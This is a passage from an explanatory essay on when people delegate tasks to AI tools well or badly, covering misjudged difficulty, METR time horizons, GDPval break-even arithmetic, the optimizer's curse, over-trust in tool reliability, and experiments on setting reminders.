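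Some of the hard–easy effect in older research may come from how researchers sorted the tasks. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of answering any question in a large set correctly and says so every time, so she is perfectly calibrated. She will still get nine right on some ten-question quizzes and five on others by luck. A researcher who labels the first group "easy" and the second "hard" will find that she underrated herself by two points on the easy quizzes and overrated herself by two on the hard ones. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which a result that is extreme partly by luck tends to be paired with a less extreme one.

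Moore and Healy's result is much less open to this objection, because they chose the easy and hard quizzes in advance, and luck can't explain average scores of 8.86 and 0.71. But their scale had a lowest and a highest possible score. A student who scored zero could only estimate their score correctly or too high, so even random errors would have pushed up the average estimate on the hard quizzes.

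Critics also argue that researchers often picked unusually tricky questions, which made people look more overconfident than they would on a random sample of questions from a familiar subject. Moore and Healy accept that random samples reduce the bias, which their own theory predicts, because such samples include easy questions and people judge themselves more accurately on familiar material.

Grieco and Hogarth tested the regression explanation in four experiments and found that it predicted how people estimated their own performance, but predicted less well how they ranked themselves against others. Regression is therefore partly an objection to the hard–easy effect and partly the best explanation of it. People have made no error when the researcher's sorting creates the pattern, but the errors are real when people pull their estimates towards what they expected, even if nobody could have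 done better with the same information.

The students in the table gave their estimates after taking the quiz, but people normally decide whether to delegate before they start a task. They have less information at that point, so their estimates should depend even more on what such tasks are usually like, and the effect could well be larger. The experiment also measured the chance of getting things right, which doesn't necessarily correspond to the time or effort a task takes.

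### Expected and experienced effort

Moore and Healy's explanation suggests that people overestimate the effort easy tasks will take and underestimate it for gruelling ones. Many people have put off a task for weeks and then found it wasn't so bad, but other tasks turn out worse than expected, so this common experience doesn't show that people generally overestimate effort.

Measuring how well people judge a task's difficulty means comparing ratings made before the task with ratings made after it, using the same questions. Suppose someone expects a mental demand of 70 out of 100 and afterwards reports 55. She may have overestimated the effort by 15 points, or she may have expected the right amount and then given a lower rating because she was relieved to be finished. The average NASA-TLX score is even harder to interpret because it includes a rating of how successful people feel, which they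 can't know beforehand. Yu and colleagues had one group predict and another do the task, for work with and without a chatbot. With this design, people have no earlier rating to stay consistent with, but the comparison can only show an average error.

People are also more likely to discover that they underestimated a task's effort than that they overestimated it. They will probably start a task they underestimate and find out, but they may delegate or avoid one they overestimate, which leaves them no reason to change their minds. Overestimates could therefore last longer, even if both errors were equally common at first.

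### What is hard for somebody else

People know even less about others' performance than about their own, so Moore and Healy predict that estimates of others will stay even closer to what the estimator expected beforehand. On a hard task, people therefore overrate themselves but overrate others more, so they conclude that they are worse than average. On an easy task, they conclude that they are better than average. Someone with a difficult job might therefore be too optimistic about doing it themselves and still give it to a colleague, because they are even more optimistic about the colleague.

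Experts also have trouble judging how hard a task is because they no longer experience the difficulty. In the mobile-phone and Lego experiments in *The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999), people with different amounts of experience predicted how long beginners would take. Those with the most expertise predicted worst. They underestimated the times, and techniques meant to correct this did little. People with intermediate skill may be better judges, since they know what the task involves and can still remember struggling with it.

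The paper folders also grew more optimistic with practice, but they were at least predicting their own performance. An expert who plans a beginner's work relies on their own experience, which becomes less relevant as the expert grows more skilled. The expert may still be the best person to check the beginner's work.

### Guessing what an AI system will manage

People's own sense of how hard a task is gives them a reasonable starting point for judging whether someone else can do it, because most people who can solve a hard equation can also add two numbers. But AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the *jagged frontier*.

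MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a 2024 study in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people whether an AI had answered one question correctly and asked whether they expected it to answer another. People generalized in consistent ways, much as they would about a person. When mistakes had serious consequences, some of the more capable models did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged which questions those models would get right.

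Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people predicted how well ChatGPT would do on maths problems from how hard the problems were for humans, although the two were uncorrelated for the problems in the experiment. People also inferred too much from a failure on an easy problem. If a colleague can't work out 15% of 80, it is reasonable to doubt their ability to do statistics, but the same mistake by a language model may be weak evidence of what else it can do.

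People make a similar mistake about an AI's choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predicted other humans' decisions much more accurately than an AI's, and expected the AI to choose as they would.

However, failures on easy tasks don't always discourage people from using an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

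The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance and was smaller than Anthis and colleagues had expected. It may have been small because participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they had less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it made. People rarely get such a summary outside an experiment.

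The bids also suggest that people reacted weakly to the error rate. Someone who doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents for a 50% chance of winning 50 cents, so the average bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% participants had just watched. Some of that gap is reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked gambling. But the expected success rate fell by only 12 percentage points when the observed rate fell by 40.

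People were also slow to learn in an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed for each task but differed between tasks. As participants saw its results, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

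Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Some carryover is sensible, since a system that is bad at grammar might be bad at other things too. It becomes a problem when a person doesn't use much better evidence about the new task, or when good grammar makes an invented train timetable seem more credible.

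How much people learn from a result also depends on who or what they think produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human. People may therefore be slow to notice that a tool is good at something, even after watching it succeed.

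### Does the time a person needs predict an AI's success?

Using human difficulty to predict an AI's performance is only a mistake if the two are unrelated. For some kinds of work, they are related quite closely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure based on this relationship, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, fits a curve to each system's results, which can take the form

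$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the system's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that chance is one half.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard each task was for AI models by looking only at which models solved which tasks. They then compared these estimates with human times and found that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time. Going from 10 minutes to 20 adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. This is good evidence that human time partly reflects difficulty for AI, at least across many tasks.

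A task's length is much less useful for predicting whether an AI will succeed at that particular task than for predicting its success rate across many tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. A person who knows that a task takes two hours might put the AI's chances at 50%, but for most such tasks the right answer is close to either 0% or 100%, and the person can't tell which from the task's length.

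How long a task takes also depends on who does it. To measure task length, METR hires skilled professionals who are new to the task, and it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An engineer who knows the project might finish it in 30 minutes. If she compares her 30 minutes with a published time horizon, she will underestimate how hard the task is for the AI.

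The relationship also differs between fields. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable for its software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

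*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on office-style work, which they do by operating a computer through its screen. It counts a task as hard for agents if five AI models earned an average of less than 30% of the available credit on it.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| More than 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Less than 30 minutes | 44.4% |

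Longer tasks were harder for the agents, but more than four in ten of the short tasks were hard for them too. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difficulty of these short tasks to the demands of seeing and using the screen, which people handle without thinking of them as work. Someone who went by their own sense of difficulty would delegate these tasks with confidence.

Many studies of AI use have an AI model estimate how long a task would take a person, instead of timing people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) checked such estimates against 1,000 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is enough to separate simple tasks from complicated ones, but it leaves more than half of the variation in human times unexplained. The estimates also tended to be longer than the human times, perhaps partly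 because the comparison used only the fastest solvers.

The same caution applies to figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents, working without human help, finished the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. Between August and mid-October, they completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

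Doubling the length of a task thus went with an 11-point drop in success, while the gap between these two kinds of work was 54 points. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different periods and the two kinds of work may also differ in length. Still, a researcher at OpenAI would probably learn more about an agent's chances of success from the kind of task than from its length.

These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they gave the agents long tasks only when those looked promising, the true drop in success with length would be larger than 11 points. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better decisions about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

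## When does a wrong estimate lead to a wrong decision to delegate?

A wrong estimate leads to a wrong choice only when it makes the slower method look faster. Many errors don't do this, because they cancel out or because one method is so much faster that it looks faster even when the estimate is poor. But people whose estimates are unbiased can still delegate too much or too little, because they act on the estimates that happen to look good.

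### When errors cancel

If only time matters, a person should delegate a task when they predict a positive time saving. Writing $S$ for the true saving, $t_H - t_A$, the error in the predicted saving is

$$\hat{S} - S = (\hat{t}_H - t_H) - (\hat{t}_A - t_A)$$

The error in the predicted saving is the error in own time minus the error in assisted time. The office worker with the 40-page document underestimated her own time by 10 minutes and her assisted time by 35, so she overestimated the saving by 25 minutes. If she had underestimated both times by 35 minutes, the errors would have cancelled out and she would have correctly predicted the saving of 20 minutes.

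When someone misjudges two methods by the same percentage, the predicted saving is wrong, but the faster method still looks faster. Someone who expected both methods to take half as long as they do would predict 35 minutes by hand and 25 with the chatbot, a saving of 10 minutes instead of 20. So the planning fallacy doesn't by itself imply that people delegate too little. People who are equally optimistic about both methods may miss deadlines, but their choice suffers only when they are more optimistic about one method than the other.

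When a wrong estimate leads to the wrong choice, the time lost is the true difference between the two methods, however bad the estimate was. A person who keeps a task that the tool would have done 15 minutes faster loses 15 minutes, and one who delegates a task that the tool makes five minutes slower loses five. An error in the predicted difference reverses the choice only if it is larger than the true difference, so the time lost is always smaller than the error. Errors reverse the choice most easily when the two methods take about the same time, and that is also when the wrong choice wastes the least time. Most single mistakes therefore waste little time, but a five-minute mistake on each of 240 working days adds up to 20 hours a year.

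### When the tool may fail

To allow for failures, suppose a person spends $c$ minutes on *overhead*, which means instructing the tool, waiting for it and checking the result. With probability $p$ the result is good enough. Otherwise they throw it away and do the task themselves. On average, the assisted time is

$$t_A = c + (1 - p)\,t_H$$

This is less than $t_H$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{t_H}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. With 15 minutes of overhead, it is 25% for a one-hour task and 75% for a 20-minute task. Long tasks can therefore be worth delegating to a tool that usually fails, though tools tend to fail more often on long tasks.

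In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this formula to estimate how much time AI models could save professionals in 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while the models produced drafts within about five minutes. The break-even probability was therefore about 28%. A draft counted as a success only if expert graders preferred it to a human expert's work.

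| Model | Success rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A speed of 1× means that the expert takes as long with the model as without it. GPT-4o's success rate is below the break-even probability, so using it would slow the experts down, and o4-mini is barely worth using. Repeated attempts help with the three better models but make the slowdown from GPT-4o much worse, because after a failed attempt the expert faces the same choice with the same break-even probability.

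That reasoning assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the chance may rise as the expert improves the instructions. It may also fall, because a failure can mean the model can't do the task, as with the METR tasks that GPT-5 always failed. After one or two failures, a person should probably lower their estimate of $p$ before trying again.

Newer models exceed the threshold more easily. The essay *Management as AI superpower* applies the same reasoning to GPT-5.2, whose drafts matched or beat the experts' work 72% of the time. Unlike the figures in the table, this one counts ties as successes. On a seven-hour task with an hour of checking, the formula gives an average saving of about four hours before subtracting the time needed to write the instructions, while the essay puts the saving at three hours.

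The formula underestimates the tool's benefit if a failed draft is still useful. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore treats the 1.12× for GPT-5 as the bottom of a range. If no draft needed any repair, the figure would be 3.56×. Even a perfect model could hardly exceed that, because reviewing a draft takes more than a quarter of the time an expert needs to do the task.

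### Which errors matter most

Subtracting the average assisted time from own time gives a saving of

$$S = p\,t_H - c$$

An error in estimating overhead changes the predicted saving by its full amount, but an error in estimating one's own time is multiplied by $p$, the probability that the tool succeeds. If the tool succeeds half the time, someone who underestimates their own time by 20 minutes underestimates the saving by only 10, because they also underestimate how long they would need to redo the task after a failure.

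An error in $p$ matters more for longer tasks. Overestimating the chance of success by 10 percentage points adds two minutes to the predicted saving on a 20-minute task, but 42 minutes on a seven-hour task. A person delegating short tasks should therefore worry most about overhead, and a person delegating long ones about whether the tool will succeed.

The table below gives two invented cases in which a person makes the wrong choice. Times are in minutes.

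| | Own time | Overhead | Chance of success | Assisted time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer task, true values | 60 | 15 | 0.5 | 45 | 15 |
| Longer task, as believed | 40 | 15 | 0.3 | 43 | −3 |
| Shorter task, true values | 20 | 15 | 0.5 | 25 | −5 |
| Shorter task, as believed | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 15 | 5 |

The person with the longer task under-delegates. They expect it to take 43 minutes with the tool and 40 without it, so they keep the task and lose an average of 15 minutes. Correcting either of their two errors would have been enough to make them delegate. If they had known the tool's chance of success, they would have expected 35 minutes with it and 40 without it. If they had instead known how long the task would take them, they would have expected 57 minutes with the tool and 60 without it.

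The person with the shorter task over-delegates. They allow five minutes for overhead, perhaps because they only think about typing the request, and expect to save five minutes, but on average they lose five. The loss may be hard to notice, because half the time the tool succeeds and they finish in 15 minutes, which is faster than doing the task by hand. The other half of the time they need 35 minutes. Someone who remembers the successes better than the failures could go on believing that the tool helps.

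If a failed draft halved the remaining work, the average assisted time would be 20 minutes, and it would make no difference whether they delegated. So whether someone is over-delegating can depend on how much they can salvage from a bad result.

### Why unbiased estimates can mislead

Suppose a person considers delegating many different tasks, and the true savings vary around an average of $\mu$ minutes. Their estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If the errors are independent of the true savings, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the expected saving on a task is halfway between the estimate and the average:

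$$E[S \mid \hat{S}] = \frac{\hat{S} + \mu}{2}$$

This is the formula for the students' quiz scores with a weight of one half, so an estimate far above average is probably too high.

If the tool adds 20 minutes to the average task, a person who estimates that it will save 10 minutes on a particular task should expect it to add five. They should delegate only if they estimate a saving of more than 20 minutes. If the tool saves 20 minutes on average, they should delegate even when they estimate that it will be slower, as long as they estimate that it will be less than 20 minutes slower.

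The next table shows what happens when the tool adds 20 minutes to a task on average, and the true savings and the errors each have a standard deviation of 20 minutes.

| Tasks delegated | Share of all tasks | Average estimated saving | Average true saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −20 min | −20 min |
| Those with an estimate above 0 | 24% | 17 min | −2 min |
| Those with an estimate above 20 min | 8% | 33 min | 6 min |

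Someone who trusts their estimates expects to save 17 minutes on each task they delegate, but loses two minutes instead. Their estimates contain useful information, because the tasks they choose go much better than the average task would have. But they would still be slightly better off never using the tool.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for decisions in general. Someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the best-looking option is likely to be one whose estimate was too favourable. The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

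The same applies to time estimates. If a spreadsheet, a chatbot and working by hand would all take equally long, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the method that looks fastest will take an average of 8.5 minutes longer than predicted. This overrun shrinks as the methods' true times differ more, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 paper, *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, it would average 5.4 minutes if the true times were 10 minutes apart and 0.7 minutes if they were 30 apart. The person would choose the fastest method 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

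A choice can turn out worse than estimated and still have been the right one. When all the options are estimated equally well and look similar beforehand, the one with the best estimate is still the best choice. The bigger danger in delegation is that the options are not estimated equally well. A person may know from years of practice how long tasks take them, but have to guess how long the same tasks would take with a new tool. They will then tend to hand over the tasks for which that guess was too low.

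### Which projects get started

Choosing projects by noisy estimates may explain some of the overruns that researchers blame on optimism or deceit. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, consider a planner who approves a project if its predicted payoff is above some threshold. This is the same rule as delegating when the predicted saving is positive. They prove that approved projects have lower payoffs than predicted, on average, even if the predictions across all projects are unbiased.

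In one simulation, researchers took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, and added random errors. They then selected the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. Even though the simulation included no optimism or dishonesty, errors of about 30% led to selected projects that cost around 15% more than predicted, with benefits that fell short by a similar amount.

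Raising the threshold makes the disappointment larger, because a project then needs a more favourable error to pass. But it also raises the average true payoff, as the stricter rule did in the table above. So if a tool keeps saving less time than a person predicted, they may be right to require a larger predicted saving before delegating, even though the savings on the tasks they delegate will then fall further short of their predictions.

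In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) studied the same effect among software professionals, who estimated a set of programming tasks and then completed them. He concluded that selection could explain much of the overrun in software projects, and that few software providers were aware of it. His field evidence was consistent with this explanation, but also with others. In a study of 20 developers, he found that the lower an estimate was, the more likely the work was to exceed it.

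Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate the effect with ten painters who bid for the same job. Even if the painters are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the time, a customer who takes the lowest bid will usually get a painter who underestimated. They suggest that a software company competing with five to ten others might add about 15% to its estimate to compensate. But a low estimate can also be a sign of skill. When they asked seven companies to bid for a project and then complete it, the company with by far the lowest time estimate, 18% of the median, finished on time and did good work.

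A similar selection happens when someone decides which tasks to give a chatbot. They will pick those with the largest predicted savings, so the savings will tend to be smaller than predicted. The tasks they keep will tend to be those they expect to do faster than they actually will. Both can happen even if they are not generally too optimistic about the chatbot or their own speed.

### Wrong beliefs about a tool's reliability

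The break-even rule assumes that people notice every failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker redoes the task if they catch an error, and the task fails if they miss one. The worker can also fail when working alone.

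The best choice is always one of three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, or delegating it without checking. Mixing these is never better, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates. If delegating is worthwhile, the worker should delegate everything. A small change in a worker's ability or beliefs can therefore switch them from doing all of their work by hand to delegating all of it.

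In the model's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure. If the worker is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth the effort, delegating lowers their chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units. They should delegate only if doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort.

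| Believed success rate of the AI | Delegates if working by hand costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 units |
| 65% (correct) | 1.4 units |
| 70% | 0.7 units |

Overestimating the AI by five percentage points halves the threshold. A worker who could do the task with one unit of effort would then delegate it, even though they would be better off doing it themselves. Underestimating the AI by the same amount leads a worker who would need 1.8 units of effort to do a task they should delegate.

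Huang and colleagues find that, across workers of all abilities, believing that the AI succeeds 70% of the time increases over-delegation and makes more workers' output worse for their employer than it was without AI. Believing that it succeeds 60% of the time leads more of them to work by hand. Underestimating the AI is therefore safer in this model, because it prevents some of the harm, but it also prevents some of the benefit.

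A worker's choice can hurt the employer even when the worker's beliefs are correct. In the example, a success is worth 26 units more to the employer than a failure, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. If working by hand takes 1.5 units of effort, delegating without checking leaves the worker 0.1 units better off and the employer 2.15 units worse off. The earlier point that mistakes near break-even do little harm applies only to the person whose gains and losses determine the choice.

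A worker who gets slightly better at spotting errors may switch from working by hand to delegating, even though they still miss too many errors for this to benefit the employer. A worker under time pressure may also delegate without checking, because they have no time to do the task by hand or check the result carefully.

These results come from a model with numbers that Huang and colleagues chose for illustration, so they don't show how often people over-delegate in practice. The switches are sharp partly because Huang and colleagues assumed that the cost of delegating rises in proportion to the amount delegated. When they added a cost that rises faster than that, some workers in the model delegated only part of their work, but the main results held.

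### Trusting the tool too much or too little

A wrong belief about reliability also affects how long people check work after delegating it. In Lijo's model, a person who keeps looking for an error has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. They should stop when the harm that another minute is likely to prevent no longer justifies the time.

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. If the AI makes an error in 20% of its drafts, the person should check each draft for about 16 minutes. If they wrongly believe the rate is 2%, they will check for only about four. They save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but ten times as many errors get through, so they lose a net average of 33.5 minutes per draft.

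The opposite mistake wastes less time. If the true rate is 2% and the person believes it is 20%, they spend 12 extra minutes on each draft, but they also catch some extra errors, which reduces the average loss to seven minutes. Under the simple time rule, a five-minute loss is equally bad whether it comes from delegating too much or too little. But when missed errors have serious consequences, trusting a tool too much is worse than trusting it too little by the same factor.

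Lijo tested part of this with AI systems as the checkers. The reviewing model could look up nine figures in a short financial brief. When told that 3% of briefs contained an error, it looked up seven fewer figures on average than when told the true rate of 30%. It left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Its instructions stated costs explicitly, so the experiment is weak evidence about people, who seldom have a number for the cost of a mistake.

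### What a time-only rule leaves out

A tool can save time but lower the quality of the work. Lijo suggests comparing the two effects with a *break-even defect cost*, the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks, the break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less time than that to fix.

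Huang and colleagues give an example of a trade-off between speed and accuracy in medical diagnosis. One clinician judged 38 cases with and without AI, and took about a third less time with it. The clinician matched the experts' verdict on every condition in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but if it were real, the time saved would not be worth the loss of accuracy.

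Rare disasters are harder to account for. Expert graders judged that about 3% of the GPT-5 drafts that lost to human work would have been catastrophic if used, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues' time formula leaves out the harm from such mistakes. How much they matter depends on how easily people can catch them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the difficulty and cost of checking a result among the features that determine whether a task is suitable to delegate. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while a person may need to redo much of a market analysis to check it.

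Averages also hide how much the time varies. For the 60-minute task, delegating takes 15 minutes if the tool succeeds and 75 if it fails. Delegating is 15 minutes faster on average, so someone who has all day should delegate, but someone with a deadline in 65 minutes should do the task by hand.

Delegating a task can be reasonable even when it takes longer, if it saves effort. The person who over-delegated the 20-minute task spent an average of five extra minutes, but they may reasonably prefer that if they hate the task and don't mind checking. Their mistake was to think that they were saving time. Someone who knowingly accepts the extra five minutes hasn't made a mistake. An outsider who sees only the times therefore can't tell whether a person misjudged the task or disliked the work.

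Practice with a tool can reduce the overhead and raise the chance of success, so it may be right to delegate for a while even when that takes longer than doing the task oneself. If the overhead on the 20-minute task fell from 15 minutes to eight, delegating would take 18 minutes on average, which is less than doing it oneself. Practice at the task itself shortens the time a person needs to do it alone, and *Management as AI superpower* argues that knowing a subject also helps people give better instructions and spot mistakes. A person who delegates everything may therefore gradually lose the skill they need to delegate well.

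Waiting time counts as overhead only if the person can't use it. If eight of the 15 minutes of overhead on the 20-minute task were waiting, and the person answered mail meanwhile, delegating would take an average of 17 minutes of their time instead of 25. Using the waiting time would make little difference for the GDPval tasks, because the models needed only a few minutes and the reviews took almost two hours. It matters more for an AI agent that works for an hour. But the person may need a few minutes to remember where they were when they return to the task, and they can lose much of the time they gained if they interrupt their other work to check whether the tool has finished.

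## Do people hand over too much or too little to ordinary tools and algorithms?

People hand over too much to some tools and too little to others. In laboratory games, they set more reminders than would earn them the most points, but they give too few tasks to algorithms that would do them better, and they often choose the wrong tasks to give. Whether they hand over too much or too little depends mainly on how good they think they and the tool are, and on how much effort they want to spend. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or points rather than time, so they show whether people choose the more accurate method, but not whether it saves time.

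### The optimal reminders task

Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, studied how people choose between their own memory and reminders. Their computer task lets researchers calculate when each person ought to use a reminder. Later studies vary the details. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a box on the screen shows up to six numbered yellow circles at a time. The player moves 25 circles in total, in numerical order, dragging most of them to the bottom edge. The other ten first appear in blue, orange or purple and fade to yellow after two seconds, and the player must drag each of these to the edge that matches its original colour. By the time a circle's turn comes, the player has usually moved several others and seen more coloured ones, so its colour is easy to forget.

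Players can set a reminder by moving a special circle next to the correct edge as soon as it appears. Its position then shows them where it has to go, much as a parcel left by the front door reminds someone to post it.

Before some rounds, players choose between relying on memory, which earns 10 points for each special circle they get right, and using reminders, which earns fewer. The number of points on offer for reminders varies between 1 and 9. In other rounds the game forces them to use one method or the other, which shows how accurate they are with each. If $a_M$ is a player's accuracy from memory and $a_R$ is their accuracy with reminders, the two methods earn the same on average when the offer for reminders is

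$$\text{optimal indifference point} = 10 \times \frac{a_M}{a_R}$$

A player who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders has an optimal indifference point of 6. She should use reminders when the game offers 7 points for them and rely on memory when it offers 5.

The *actual indifference point* is the offer at which a player switches. Researchers estimate it from all of the player's choices. *Reminder bias* is the optimal indifference point minus the actual one, so it is positive for someone who uses reminders too much. If the player above switches at 4 points, her bias is +2. When the game offers 5 points, she will choose reminders and earn 5 points per special circle instead of 6.

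Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024) explain in *Intention offloading* that counting how often people set reminders would not show whether they use them too much or too little. Suppose two players earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided and fewer for each item they remember with a reminder. Both are always right with reminders and switch to them once a reminded item is worth 6 points, so they set the same number. One gets 40% right from memory, so he should have switched at 4 points and uses reminders too little. The other gets 80% right, so she should have switched at 8 points and uses them too much.

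### Too many reminders on average

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews five studies that used this task, all of which found that people set too many reminders. Individual differences in this bias were stable over time. People with poorer memories set more reminders, so people's choices overall were partly sensible.

In the largest recent study, *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025), 600 people played a shorter version of the game. They got 59.2% of special circles right from memory and 96.1% with reminders, and their average reminder bias was 0.52 points. A player with those accuracies should switch at about 6.2 points, but one with the average bias would switch at about 5.6. Since the offers were whole numbers, the biased player would choose wrongly only when offered 6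 points, and would then lose about 0.15 points per special circle.

So the average mistake lowered scores only slightly, but players' biases varied a lot, with results that imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the biases followed a normal distribution, roughly four in ten players used too few reminders by this measure. Some of that spread is probably noise, because each player's accuracy with each method was estimated from only 24 special circles.

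### Low confidence

One reason people set too many reminders is that they underrate their memory. Players in the 2025 study expected to remember 55.6% of the special circles, 3.6 percentage points less than they actually remembered. Someone who acted on that belief would switch to reminders about 0.4 points too early, which is most of the average bias.

That calculation probably overstates the effect of confidence, because players did not act on their confidence so exactly. The correlation between overconfidence and reminder bias was only −0.2. Chance could also produce some of this correlation, because both scores depend on the same measured accuracy. A player who does well in the memory rounds by luck will seem both to have underrated her memory and to have used too many reminders.

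Other experiments provide stronger evidence. In a simpler version of the game, described in Gilbert and colleagues' review, people first played from memory and then could set reminders. Those who had been less confident set more reminders, regardless of their accuracy. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, also tested people who had to think of the reminder strategy themselves. These people set fewer reminders than those who had received instructions, but in both groups less confident people set more.

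The best evidence that confidence affects how much people rely on reminders comes from an experiment that manipulated it. Researchers gave some players easier practice rounds, and told some players that their performance was excellent and others who did equally well that they had room for improvement. Easy practice and praise made people more confident but no more accurate, and people who became more confident relied less on reminders. This suggests that correcting people's view of their memory could improve their choices, and Ngai and Gilbert have tested training designed to do so.

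The confidence that matters seems to be specific to the task. Sachdeva and Gilbert had 138 people compare grids of squares and play the reminder game. Confidence about the grids was related to how many reminders people set, but not to their reminder bias. This was because confidence about the grids partly reflected real differences in ability, even though the researchers had adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy similar.

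### Effort and risk

Low confidence can't be the only reason people use too many reminders. In the experiment with praise and easy practice, the players who received both became overconfident, which should have made them use too few reminders, but they still used too many.

Remembering takes effort, so people may give up some points to avoid it. In another experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, Sachdeva and Gilbert paid some players according to their performance, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. If misjudging their memory were the only problem, payment should have made no difference, because players would already have been choosing what they believed would earn the most. The reduction is good evidence that something besides mistaken confidence is involved. Effort is a likely candidate, although the money may also have made people think harder about the choice.

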